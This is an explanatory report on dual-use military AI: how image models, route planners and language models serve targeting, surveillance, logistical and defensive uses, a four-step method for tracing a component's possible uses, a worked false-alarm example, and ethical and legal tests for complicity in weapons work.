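# Dual-use military AI and surveillance technology: how to separate defensive, logistical and targeting uses

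## Military AI and the four kinds of use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose targets, watch people and places, maintain equipment and stop incoming weapons. Much of the underlying software is the same. An image-recognition model, which finds and labels objects in pictures, can be trained to pick out tanks for an artillery unit to strike, match faces in camera footage, find cracks in a propeller, or spot a roadside bomb before a convoy reaches it. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists image recognition as an aid to analysing targets, detecting snipers and improvised bombs, and maintaining equipment.

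People usually have to tell these uses apart early and with little information. An engineer has to do it when a manager proposes the project, a company reviewer before the contract is final, a funder before paying, and an official before buying the system or licensing its export. All of them have to do it again if the customer moves the model to a different job (repurposing).

### Dual use and the four kinds

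Dual-use technology usually means technology that serves both civilian and military ends. It is common in military logistics. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) observes that armed forces often adapt civilian software for transport and inventory. General-purpose language models have increased this transfer from civilian to military use. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can customise such a model for military work, so a smaller state can license one instead of paying to build its own.

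The term also covers technology that serves several military purposes, as the image-recognition model does. This sense matters more here because a reviewer who knows that the customer is an army can conclude that the use is military but still does not know which military use it is.

| Kind of use | What it covers | What the image-recognition model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting use | Work that helps decide what or whom to strike, or that guides the strike | Label vehicles in drone footage as possible targets |
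| Surveillance use | Work that collects or analyses information about people or places | Match faces at a checkpoint against a database |
| Logistical use | Work that moves, supplies, repairs or staffs forces | Find cracks in propeller blades |
| Defensive use | Work that protects people or equipment from an attack | Pick out a roadside bomb or an incoming projectile |

"Defensive" describes what the equipment does, not who is in the right. If an invaded country uses software to find the invader's headquarters and then shells it, the software has a targeting use, while the invader's missile shield has a defensive one. Surveillance ranges from watching one suspect to mass surveillance, which covers a whole population or group without individual suspicion. In some countries, as Persi Paoli and colleagues note, soldiers also support the police, guard borders and fight organised crime, so a military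 surveillance system may well be used on the country's own residents. A system can belong to two kinds at once, for instance if its surveillance records are used to compile a list of targets.

Two further terms describe how much of a decision people make. A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker analysis, options or recommendations. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), such systems go back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees; developers now train them on data. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons are not new either. The paper's examples include the Harpy, an Israeli missile that attacks radars.

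### The targeting cycle

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, describes military targeting as a process that starts well before any use of force and runs from ministers down to the operator of a weapon. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, which is the moment of the strike. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target during planning, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge while operations are under way.

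The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, breaks dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain. Deliberate targeting differs from dynamic targeting in timing but not in substance, so the six steps are a general guide to where a piece of software fits in either process.

In the *find* step, commanders set priorities and plan what the sensors should look for. Machines do most of the searching because there is too much data for staff to handle unaided. Tollast and colleagues describe direction-finding equipment that can classify dozens of radio sources at once, and ground radars that can detect scores of vehicles and people, possibly hundreds.

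*Fix.* Staff confirm what the object is and locate it precisely enough to permit an attack. Software can combine data from several sensors and work out where a picture was taken. People decide whether to divert a drone from another job for a closer look. Relying on a single sensor is risky because direction finding loses accuracy at long range and the enemy can send false signals.

*Track.* Sensors watch the target continuously, and if they lose it, staff have to go back to fixing or even finding. Software can follow an object from frame to frame. Analysts can also track a target backwards by replaying recordings to see where it came from, such as a base camp. The US Air Force found this especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. It works only if somebody was already recording the area before the target attracted attention, which is one reason why surveillance and targeting are hard to separate.

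*Target.* This step has the same name as the whole process. Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to achieve it, then check the plan against the law, the rules of engagement and the list of places that forces may not strike. They also estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. This can be the slowest step. Software can list weapon options and predict blast damage, but a person with the authority to do so must accept any remaining risk to civilians.

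To engage a target, someone confirms that it is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. An autonomous weapon system makes the final selection and carries out the attack. In a more limited use of autonomy, a human picks the target and software guides a drone over the last stretch, in case jamming cuts the radio link.

*Assess.* Sensors gather evidence of the result, software can help estimate the damage, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

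Within this scheme, the authority to attack varies with the type of mission and target. For planned missions, it normally rests with the weapon's operator once commanders have approved the mission. For dynamic targets, a commander may delegate it to an operations centre, while ministers decide the most sensitive cases. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, stress that decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels influence one another. Pulling the trigger is therefore only a small part of the human role.

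The steps can also merge, as when an armed drone that detects a target completes find and fix almost together. Tollast and colleagues describe a possible chain with no human involvement, in which a satellite detects something, and a drone investigates it and instantly sends coordinates to an artillery unit. A buyer could acquire those parts separately without ever ordering an autonomous weapon, because the autonomy would come from the connections between them.

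Work done far from the front can contribute heavily to targeting. After the American air operation over Libya in 2011, Major General Margaret Woodward credited the Air Force Targeting Center, which supported the operation from outside the theatre, with about 75 per cent of the targets and 90 per cent of the weapon calculations. Targeting terms do not always indicate lethal use, because the US Air Force applies the same six targeting steps to non-lethal work, including airdrops.

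### Three rules from the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules come up in any discussion of targeting.

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
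- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules.

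None of these forbids every civilian death. They require judgements based on information that somebody else has prepared. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, argues that intelligence analysis informs all three, through the finding that something is a military objective, the weighing of proportionality, and the choice of precautions. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that AI might help by combining blast radius, population density and timing to advise on proportionality. They also describe how a surveillance drone's software could misidentify a civilian man as a combatant because its training data reflected the assumption that most combatants are men. That error would arise in the analysis, well before anyone chose a weapon, and would directly affect the judgement about distinction.

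### Upstream and downstream tasks

International debate about military AI long focused on autonomous weapons. Grand-Clément instead compiled a list of 18 upstream tasks, meaning military tasks that precede target selection and engagement, which are downstream. She drew on the literature, interviews and an expert workshop in October 2022.

Eight of the tasks belong to command and control: analysing targets, choosing weapons, assessing weapon effects, estimating collateral damage, planning the mission, preparing for contingencies, adapting manoeuvres, and judging the campaign's impact. Seven belong to information management, from cleaning and combining sensor data to analysis, summaries and secure communication. Two belong to logistics (supporting a deployment, and monitoring the condition of people and equipment) and one to training. The list does not include payroll, personnel administration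 or medical care.

Upstream tasks can still be harmful. The first task on the list is "identifying the most relevant targets", which is very close to selecting one. Software for this task is clearly in targeting use under the definitions given above. The other kinds of use do not match Grand-Clément's headings either. Surveillance has no heading of its own and falls mostly under information management. Defensive work is spread across headings, with bomb detection under analysis of the environment and force protection under logistics. The list is best read as an inventory of where AI may be used, not as a ranking by risk.

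Grand-Clément's main warning is that decision-makers may find AI less controversial in upstream tasks, where it is less visible, and may adopt it more readily there. Yet more detailed analysis, delivered faster, can speed up decisions about whom to attack. Even giving AI a task that people consider low-risk, such as classifying data or summarising reports, could affect whether and how forces use weapons. She supports this concern with reasoning rather than measurements, but it seems plausible because much of the targeting cycle consists of people acting on somebody else's analysis.

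Her account of what AI can do is now more dated than her list of tasks. In 2023 the experts disagreed about whether AI could already write reports automatically. By early 2026 Wood and colleagues could describe commercial language-model tools for such office work, one of which the German armed forces were already using.

### Why objections do not carry over

Wood and colleagues go further than separating upstream from downstream, arguing that debates should avoid the term "AI" as far as possible because it covers systems with different faults. An objection that is sound against one system may not apply to another at all. Their taxonomy, which they describe as loose and incomplete, ranges from intelligence work to back-office work.

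| Type of system | Example | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence processing | Clearview AI's face recognition; Primer's analysis of intercepted speech | Ethnic bias and false matches for faces; misread dialects for speech |
| Target recommendation | Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people as possible threats | People hand over the judgement of who may die |
| "Last mile" autonomy | A Ukrainian drone module that completes an attack after the link fails | Reliability and mistaken targets |
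| Full mission autonomy | The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed "wingman" aircraft | Overloaded commanders; pressure to reduce human input |
| Swarms | Groups of small drones that act together | Behaviour that people cannot follow; drones that lose the link |
| Maintenance | The US Air Force's PANDA | Missing data from lost aircraft; conditions that the enemy changes |
| Mission support | Automated aerial refuelling | Mostly technical performance; safety of civilians nearby |
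| War-gaming | Gamebreaker, a US research programme | Strategies that nobody can explain or predict |
| Office work | GAMECHANGER, a search tool for Pentagon policy; Ask Sage, an assistant | Altered legal terms; invented text; poisoned training data |

Some risks differ sharply between systems. Ethnic bias related to appearance is a serious concern for face recognition but barely applies to a system that transcribes radio traffic. Maintenance models have a different weakness. Catastrophic failures may destroy the aircraft along with its data, so these models have the least data on the failures that matter most. Risk also does not fall steadily with distance from the fighting. Wood and colleagues see few ethical or legal problems in automated refuelling, but they call language models highly risky even for routine office work.

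Grand-Clément's findings appear to support the opposite view. The experts she consulted raised much the same problems whatever the task: poor data, opaque reasoning and excessive reliance on the machine. She concluded that the debate about upstream tasks closely resembles the one about weapons. Wood and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that an intelligence system and a target-recommending system may make exactly the same mistakes, which differ in scale only because of the significance of the output.

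The two positions are compatible if one separates a fault from its consequences. An image-recognition model for inspecting propellers and one for identifying targets may fail for the same reason, such as training images that did not resemble the place where the army used the models, and engineers can test both for this fault in similar ways. But a false report of a crack wastes an hour of a mechanic's time, while mistaking a farm vehicle for a tank may kill the people inside. A good test result for the maintenance model is therefore little evidence about whether anyone should build the targeting model, and an objection to the targeting model is not a reason to stop using the maintenance model.

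## Tracing what a technical component can be used for

A component's name is rarely enough to tell what people will do with its output. Wood and colleagues observe that one can seldom tell from a system alone whether its use would be permissible, and that the context and the limits on use matter far more. So before anyone can judge a "vehicle detector", someone has to work out which systems it could go into and what else it would need to work there.

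### The procedure

Suppose a company sells a port authority software that counts lorries in camera footage, and a defence ministry then asks for a copy. The company's reviewer could trace what the software can be used for in four steps.

1. Name the component narrowly. "AI for logistics" is a sales description. The component is an image model that takes a video frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.
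2. State its function without its purpose. The model finds vehicles and sorts them into classes; counting lorries at a gate is merely what the port wanted it for. The list of classes belongs here, because a model with a "person" class can find people whether or not the port ever uses that class.
3. List the systems that could contain it. Besides the port gate, these might include a traffic control room, a chain of border cameras, a scouting drone and a guided munition. Systems that the ministry already owns should come first, since they are the cheapest to connect.
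4. For each system, write down what someone must still add before the model contributes to a strike or to watching people. It may be data (pictures of military vehicles from above), retraining, integration (a connection to a drone's camera, a number-plate register or a weapon) or permission (a licence, an export approval, a commander's order).

The fourth step requires most of the judgement. A long list of possible systems proves little by itself, because almost any software could end up in a weapon with enough work. It is more useful to know how much work remains and who controls it. If all that remains is a week of retraining that the ministry's own engineers can do, the company will have little influence after delivery. The company keeps some influence if the ministry would have to come back for a new licence or technical help.

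Adapting a component for surveillance often takes less than adapting it for a strike. Once the port's software can read number plates, connecting it to the register of vehicle owners turns a count of lorries into a record of who drove where.

### Why general components need little added

| Component | What it computes | Ordinary use | What a strike or surveillance use might add |
|---|---|---|---|
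| Object detection | Boxes and labels for things in a picture | Counting lorries | Labelled pictures of tanks, or a database of faces |
| Tracking | The path of one object from frame to frame | Measuring traffic flow | A link from the path to a named person or to a weapon |
| Route planning | The cheapest path across a map | Sending a van around roadworks | A map of enemy radars, with a target as the destination |
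| Language model | Text that answers or continues other text | Summarising repair reports | Intercepted messages, and an instruction to extract names and places |

These components process pixels, positions, numerical weights and words, and the military meaning comes from the data. A route planner, for example, looks for the path whose segments have the smallest total weight. A segment's weight may be the driving time for a delivery van, or the chance of being detected by radar for an attack drone. The search method can stay the same while the weights change. A language model may need even less change, because the user can describe the new task in ordinary words without retraining the model.

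Object detection usually takes more work, but general image models have reduced the amount. Developers train such a model on a large, varied collection of images, then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a general satellite-image model that the Allen Institute for AI built for environmental and humanitarian groups. According to the paper, to apply a general model, users must gather, align and prepare data, label examples, fine-tune the model and run it. Most non-profits cannot do this alone, so the institute also built a platform that simplifies the work. An army with its own analysts and image archive is much better placed to do it. Howe, one of the model's developers, told Geo Week News (2025) that fine-tuning takes only a relatively small amount of expert data.

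Some limits are technical, and a reviewer can check them. OlmoEarth was trained on images in which each pixel is ten metres across, so a large lorry would fill about one pixel. The model as released could hardly pick out a single vehicle, although it might help an analyst notice a cleared site or a new road. Finding lorries with it would require sharper images and more training. At least until somebody does that work, this limit is better evidence of what the model can be used for than the developer's good intentions.

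Even a detector built for a military purpose may have both targeting and defensive uses. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025), Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who also runs a small drone company, points out that a drone needs effectively the same image processing to identify and track a target as a defensive ground-based gun needs to track the drone.

### From research papers to surveillance patents

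The same question arises much earlier, when a researcher publishes a method. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images, contributes to surveillance technology. *Nature* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2023 preprint.

The team collected more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The citation links came from an existing database. Manual checks found that over 99 per cent of its links were correct, but it captured only 78 per cent of the links that exist. Six people read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and recorded what kind of data each one dealt with. For the full collection, the team used software to search the patents for words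 it took as signs of surveillance, and counted any patent containing at least one such word as a "surveillance patent".

In the hand-read sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about humans. Most dealt with human bodies or body parts (71 per cent of papers and 65 per cent of patents). Only one paper and one patent dealt purely with non-human data. In the word search, half of the 664 papers from the 1990s that any patent cited led to a surveillance patent (roughly 330 papers), compared with 79 per cent of the 2,327 such papers from the 2010s (more than 1,800).

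The word list is the weakest part of the method. It includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "purchase" and "pedestrian". A patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count. The team did test each word on ten random patents and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Kalluri and colleagues regard their totals as lower bounds, because some documents deal with people without mentioning them. The method probably counts some documents wrongly and misses others, and nobody has shown which error is larger. It has other limits: the papers come from a single conference, a citation does not prove that the invention depended on the paper, and companies never build many of the things they patent.

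The hand-read sample seems more reliable, though it is small and counts pictures of offices and town squares as human data. It supports the claim that work on people is normal in this field, but not the claim that four-fifths of the field's patented papers help somebody watch a population.

Perhaps the most useful finding for tracing a component's uses is that researchers often write "object" when they mean a person as well as a thing. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the small print in its first figure lists the classes "person", "people" and "person sitting". A reviewer who reads only the abstract would miss this, so the labels and sample images are a better place to look.

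Patents show what an inventor hopes to sell, but finding out who buys it is harder. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, note that attempts to trace a technology to a particular end product often fail for lack of public data, except when somebody leaks documents. They instead examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored three major vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented ties to military or surveillance work for 44 per cent. About 30 per cent of those with ties did not disclose them publicly. A sponsor's ties are weak evidence about any given paper, since a conglomerate may count because of one division, but they give an engineer a reason to ask what else the sponsor does.

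### ArduPilot in the attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. They flew with ArduPilot, a free autopilot that volunteers had developed over 18 years. According to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, ArduPilot suited the job because it keeps a drone stable even when commands arrive late over a mobile-phone network. It does this by holding the aircraft's heading and altitude and flying it between set points.

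The four kinds of addition make clear how little the autopilot itself had to change.

- *Data.* The planners needed the positions of the bases and aircraft. They also studied old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums to find weak points.
- *Retraining.* ArduPilot needed none. CSIS thinks that a separate image model, probably trained on the museum aircraft, helped operators aim, but there is no public confirmation that software carried out any strike by itself.
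- *Integration.* Each drone reportedly carried a small computer, a webcam, a mobile modem and explosives. The lorries had cabins whose roofs opened by remote control.
- *Permission.* The developers had no say, because the software was already free for anyone to use.

Weaver concludes from the footage that ArduPilot flew the drones to their last set point, where human operators apparently took over. Judging by Weaver's own prototypes, the added electronics cost only about $200 a drone. Most of the effort went into about 18 months of planning and smuggling. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, while outside observers had confirmed at least 13 by 6 June.

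ArduPilot's founders were astonished. Jason Short, who had just wanted to make flying robots, wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome" (quoted in Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*). Chris Anderson, another founder, commented that ArduPilot had started in his basement and added "Crazy" (404 Media, *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*).

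Yet more than seven years before the attack, ArduPilot (2018) had published a code of conduct that commits its developers not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems that use the software. It also tells them to try to understand the intent behind a development where a vehicle may become a weapon. In a forum thread from before the attack, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the team acknowledged that fighters were using ArduPilot in numerous conflicts and that the team could do little except refuse to help or advertise them. The same person saw only a small difference between a weapon and the search-and-rescue equipment that the project supports. Another participant was uneasy about the functions for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because dropping a bomb requires the same calculation.

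The pledge binds only the developers. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, an organisation for open-source technology, told Hamill that anyone may use such software for any lawful purpose, and that Russia could equally use ArduPilot. Refusing to help may deny a weapon-maker some expert support, but the developers cannot take back code they have already released.

### Can researchers foresee the uses?

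Joseph Redmon, who created the popular object-detection method YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), went further and stopped his computer-vision research. *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (Synced, 2020) reports that he announced this in February 2020, during an online discussion about NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work. In a post that *Code No Evil* quotes, Redmon wrote that he had loved the research, but that its military applications and the privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore".

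Other people already had the method when Redmon left, so his departure could not take it out of use. He later co-wrote OlmoEarth, so by 2025 he was working on image models again, this time for conservation and humanitarian groups.

Many researchers never face his choice because they regard their work as too far from any application. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that the label "basic research" encourages this view and shelters people from moral questions about military use. They used software to find relevant passages in 7,187 US Department of Defense calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, then read those passages closely. The 2024 call for one prestigious fellowship defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but also requires a connection to long-term national security needs. An army programme asks for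 research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and suggests that it could help "in support of field artillery targeting". Widder and colleagues also describe a debate at Carnegie Mellon University in which Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, was classed as non-weapons research because the university had not put weapons on it, which the trace would record as one missing item of integration.

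The usual reply is that authors cannot foresee every use. Brock argues along these lines when she compares restrictions on open-source software to banning knives after a stabbing. The argument is strong for a general result that thousands of people may build on. It also helps show why Kalluri and colleagues' claim to have studied uses that the authors had fully anticipated is only partly supported. The claim is fair for papers whose own text or pictures present the analysis of people as a strength, but many of the "surveillance" words come from patents that other people wrote years later.

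But a researcher can foresee a use that the funder has put in writing without foreseeing every other use. ArduPilot's history suggests a similar distinction. Short could not have predicted an attack on bombers in Siberia, but the team plainly expected somebody to turn the autopilot into a weapon. That general expectation is enough to start tracing a component's possible uses.

Widder and colleagues base their argument about basic research on calls for proposals, which describe what an agency hopes to fund, rather than on the research it eventually paid for. They chose passages for close reading and do not estimate how common such language is. Also, any army can read a lidar method published in an open journal, whoever funded it. Military funding therefore probably has more effect on which problems researchers choose, and on whether they go on to build the missing parts, than on who can use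 a published result. A call for proposals is evidence about what researchers may build next, but it cannot establish what the component can do.

### What 99 false alarms cost

Tracing a component also requires following its output to the person who acts on it. The example below is invented, and real error rates vary with place, weather and camouflage.

A detector finds 90 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. It examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks.

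| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

False alarms outnumber true ones because civilian vehicles are so much more common. Only 90 of the 189 flags, or 48 per cent, are correct. The detector still classifies 98.9 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. The share of correct flags depends heavily on the mix of traffic. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would give 4,500 true alarms and 50 false ones, and almost 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. A buyer who tested it on an evenly mixed set of pictures would therefore greatly overestimate how well it would perform on an ordinary road.

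Suppose first that the detector feeds a route warning, which steers supply convoys away from enemy trucks. If each false alarm causes a 20-minute detour, the 99 false alarms add 33 hours of driving. The detours are a nuisance, but the ten missed trucks may matter more because a convoy could encounter one. The designers might reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer trucks.

In a *supply estimate*, planners count their own army's trucks on a road to order fuel. If they treat all 189 flags as trucks when there are only 100, they will order nearly twice as much fuel as they need. But they can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong. If *m* is the true number of military trucks, the expected number of flags is 0.90*m* + 0.01(10,000 − *m*). Setting this equal to 189 gives *m* = 100. The correction works only if the error rates hold on that road. If the detector flags 2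 per cent of civilian vehicles there, it will produce 288 flags, and the same formula will give about 211 trucks.

Such a correction does not help with a watch list, because each entry refers to a particular vehicle and its driver. Police may stop and question 99 civilians, perhaps repeatedly, and pass their names to other agencies. Drivers who do not know about the list cannot contest it. The harm from an error can keep growing while the entry remains.

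On a *strike list*, the same 99 entries are civilian vehicles that an army may attack. If staff acted on the flags without further checks, they would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones, and the strikes could not be undone. If human reviewers removed nine out of ten false entries and kept all the true ones, about ten civilian vehicles would still be on the list beside 90 military trucks. The number could easily be higher if the reviewers worked from the same blurred picture that caused the error, since they would be likely to repeat it.

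## The moral and safety tests that separate one use from another

Errors are only part of the difference between a strike list and a fuel estimate. A truck detector that never made a mistake would still help an army kill the soldiers inside, and its makers would still have to decide whether they wanted to take part. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for deciding this, mostly with soldiers, arms factories and food suppliers in mind. These tests apply fairly well to software in some cases and lead to odd conclusions in others.

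### What soldiers need to fight and what they need to live

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from those who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. Walzer thought that an army may attack munitions workers in their factory, because they are engaged in the business of war, but that food workers keep their immunity from attack, because they do only what they would do for anybody.

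According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer holds that killing in war is generally permissible only if the victims have lost their right to life through something they did, as soldiers do by making themselves dangerous. He later applied similar reasoning to infrastructure. In a passage that appears in First Things' *Fruit Trees*, he accepts attacks on bridges that carry supplies to an army in the field, but he compares power and water to food, because both soldiers and civilians need them.

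This line divides logistics software. The same scheduling program falls on the munitions side when it schedules deliveries of shells and on the other side when it schedules meals. A model that finds cracks in a bomber's propellers helps the army fight. So does tank armour, even though it protects people, because nobody needs it simply to live. A company that refuses "weapons" and accepts "logistics" therefore draws a different line from Walzer's.

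Cécile Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, questions whether the line between supplying arms and supplying food marks a real moral difference. An army could not fight without food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care, as well as weapons and transport. If arms workers share responsibility because the army depends on them, it is hard to see why caterers do not. A caterer who supplies an invasion force knows what the meals make possible, even though soldiers would also need to eat in peacetime.

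According to Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, Fabre thinks that civilians who contribute to a war, such as caterers, are immune from intentional attack. She thinks they are immune only because most wars mix just and unjust aims, and civilians typically cannot know which of them their work promotes.

A weaker version of Walzer's line survives this challenge. An army can usually buy food from many suppliers, whereas a good targeting model may give it an ability it lacked. On this version, the distinction depends on how much the supplier adds to what the army can already do, so it would shrink if food were scarce, as in a siege. General software is hard to classify under either version. An object detector is like food in that traffic planners, farmers and armies all use it, but a few weeks of retraining may make it much more like a shell.

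### How directly the work causes harm

Civilians lose their protection when they take a "direct part" in hostilities, but the treaties do not define the term. *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them to count as direct participation.

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity. Failing that, it is likely to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from direct attack.
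- Direct causation: the act brings about the harm in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does so.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another. A bank robber who shoots at police during a war does not meet this condition.

The test of direct causation separates most uses. Research, weapons design and arms production normally count as indirect, and so does supplying fuel or money. Identifying and marking a target counts as direct, as does analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to the attacking troops. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives it from the factory to a port does not. The enemy may attack the truck in either case, but on the trip to the port it must count the driver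 as a civilian when it weighs proportionality.

Whether someone takes a direct part in hostilities does not depend on their distance from the fighting or on whether the attack needed their help. Someone who flies an armed drone from another continent takes a direct part, but someone who cooks for troops under fire does not. One of several lookouts in an ambush takes a direct part even if the others would have been enough, whereas arms workers may be indispensable and still contribute only indirectly.

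Suppose an engineer trains the vehicle detector in the company's office and the company sells it to the defence ministry. This is design and production, so the engineer remains protected. If the same engineer then adjusts the detector from an operations centre during an attack on a particular convoy, the work probably becomes an integral part of the attack. The engineer's act has changed even though the code may be identical, so a reviewer should treat selling a model and helping to run it as separate decisions.

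Defensive work can count as direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC holds that defending soldiers against enemy attack does, and that clearing the enemy's mines reaches the required threshold of harm. Some lawyers still consider the ICRC's guidance too generous to civilians. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that it gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and counts too few acts as direct participation. Some of the experts the ICRC consulted also wondered whether a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war, like the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War, should always keep protection from attack.

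All of this settles who may be attacked, but it is only an analogy, and sometimes a poor one, for deciding who deserves blame. The ICRC says that losing protection is not a punishment for crime. Children and people whom an army has forced to fight can lose it even though they are blameless. Conversely, arresting or deporting people does not count as direct participation if it has no military effect, and neither does abusing prisoners. A company whose face-matching software helped a government round up a minority could deserve severe blame even if nobody involved met the three conditions.

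### Complicity without a trigger

Writing on complicity, or contributing to someone else's wrong, deals with blame more directly. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin separately consider how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

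Sharing a military campaign's purpose is different from contributing to it. An engineer who deplores a bombing campaign but knowingly improves its target detector contributes a great deal without sharing its purpose, while a keen supporter who writes the army's canteen software contributes very little. A reviewer who asks only how close the work is to the weapon would identify the engineer's contribution but learn nothing about what either person knew or wanted.

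Closeness is also hard to measure. On the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere (2020), Carolina Sartorio argues that causation does not come in degrees. If she is right, an engineer's work either is or is not a cause of a death, and being ten steps away from the strike does not by itself reduce the engineer's responsibility. The steps might still matter because someone could refuse at each one, or because each makes the outcome harder to foresee. But neither reason always holds. An officer who approves every recommendation adds a step while exercising little judgment, and a funder that mentions artillery targeting in its call for proposals makes that use easy to foresee, even from many steps away.

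Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that a person can be liable to defensive harm without being causally responsible for the threat. Bazargan makes a similar argument about war profiteers who trade on a large scale in goods that an army wrongfully took from civilians. He thinks they may be liable even if they contributed nothing to the war, because they owe the victims restitution and withhold it. Few software suppliers fit that description, but his argument may be a reason for reviewers to ask where a customer's money comes from, even when the contract looks harmless.

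### Designs that outlast their purpose

The tests so far are ways to set limits on weapons work, based on the assumption that some of it is acceptable. Galliott and Forge (2021) disagree about that assumption in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. John Forge, an Australian philosopher of science, thinks all weapons research is wrong, with or without AI.

Forge starts from the principle that it is wrong to harm people without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm. He applies the same condition to providing the means of harm. Producing weapons can sometimes meet this condition, and he accepts that Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. Designing weapons is different because people can reproduce a design many times, in other places and for other ends. Soviet forces used T-34s to suppress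 the East German uprising of 1953. Nazi killing squads in the Soviet Union used a carbine that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898.

Forge does not blame Mauser for those murders. He holds designers responsible for particular killings in a conflict only if they had reason to believe that their weapon would be used in it, but he always holds them responsible for providing a means to kill. He makes no exception for defence. *The Morality of weapons research* maintains that no weapon is inherently defensive, although Forge adds that the duty not to provide the means of harm is not absolute.

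The point about copying matters more for software, because an army can duplicate a trained model at almost no cost, while a tank design still needs a tank factory. But Forge's argument does not cover all software. He distinguishes an artefact's primary purpose, which is what its designer made it to do, from fortuitous uses such as putting a flower in a rifle barrel. The primary purpose of the port's lorry counter is to count lorries, so his argument does not apply to it until somebody adapts it for strikes. A general image model is hard to classify this way because its designers meant it to do whatever users ask.

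The tank example also has a difficulty, since the Soviet factories could build tanks for a justified defence only because somebody had already designed them. If the design work was wrong, that defence depended on wrongdoing. Forge could reply that the invaders needed designers too, and that a world without weapons research would have spared everyone. That seems a better argument for a general ban than for one engineer's resignation, which leaves the other designers at work.

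### If somebody else would build it

Engineers who want to refuse a project are usually told that someone else will build it. Jai Galliott, who has worked on these questions for military forces, gives a more careful version of this argument in the exchange with Forge. Galliott argues that people with more power and resources ought to do more when a problem arises, and that withdrawing from the design process is not enough. Responsible manufacturers can foresee harms and build in limits, such as making a weapon abort its strike when it detects a Red Cross symbol. Putting things right after a less reputable manufacturer has taken over would be much harder.

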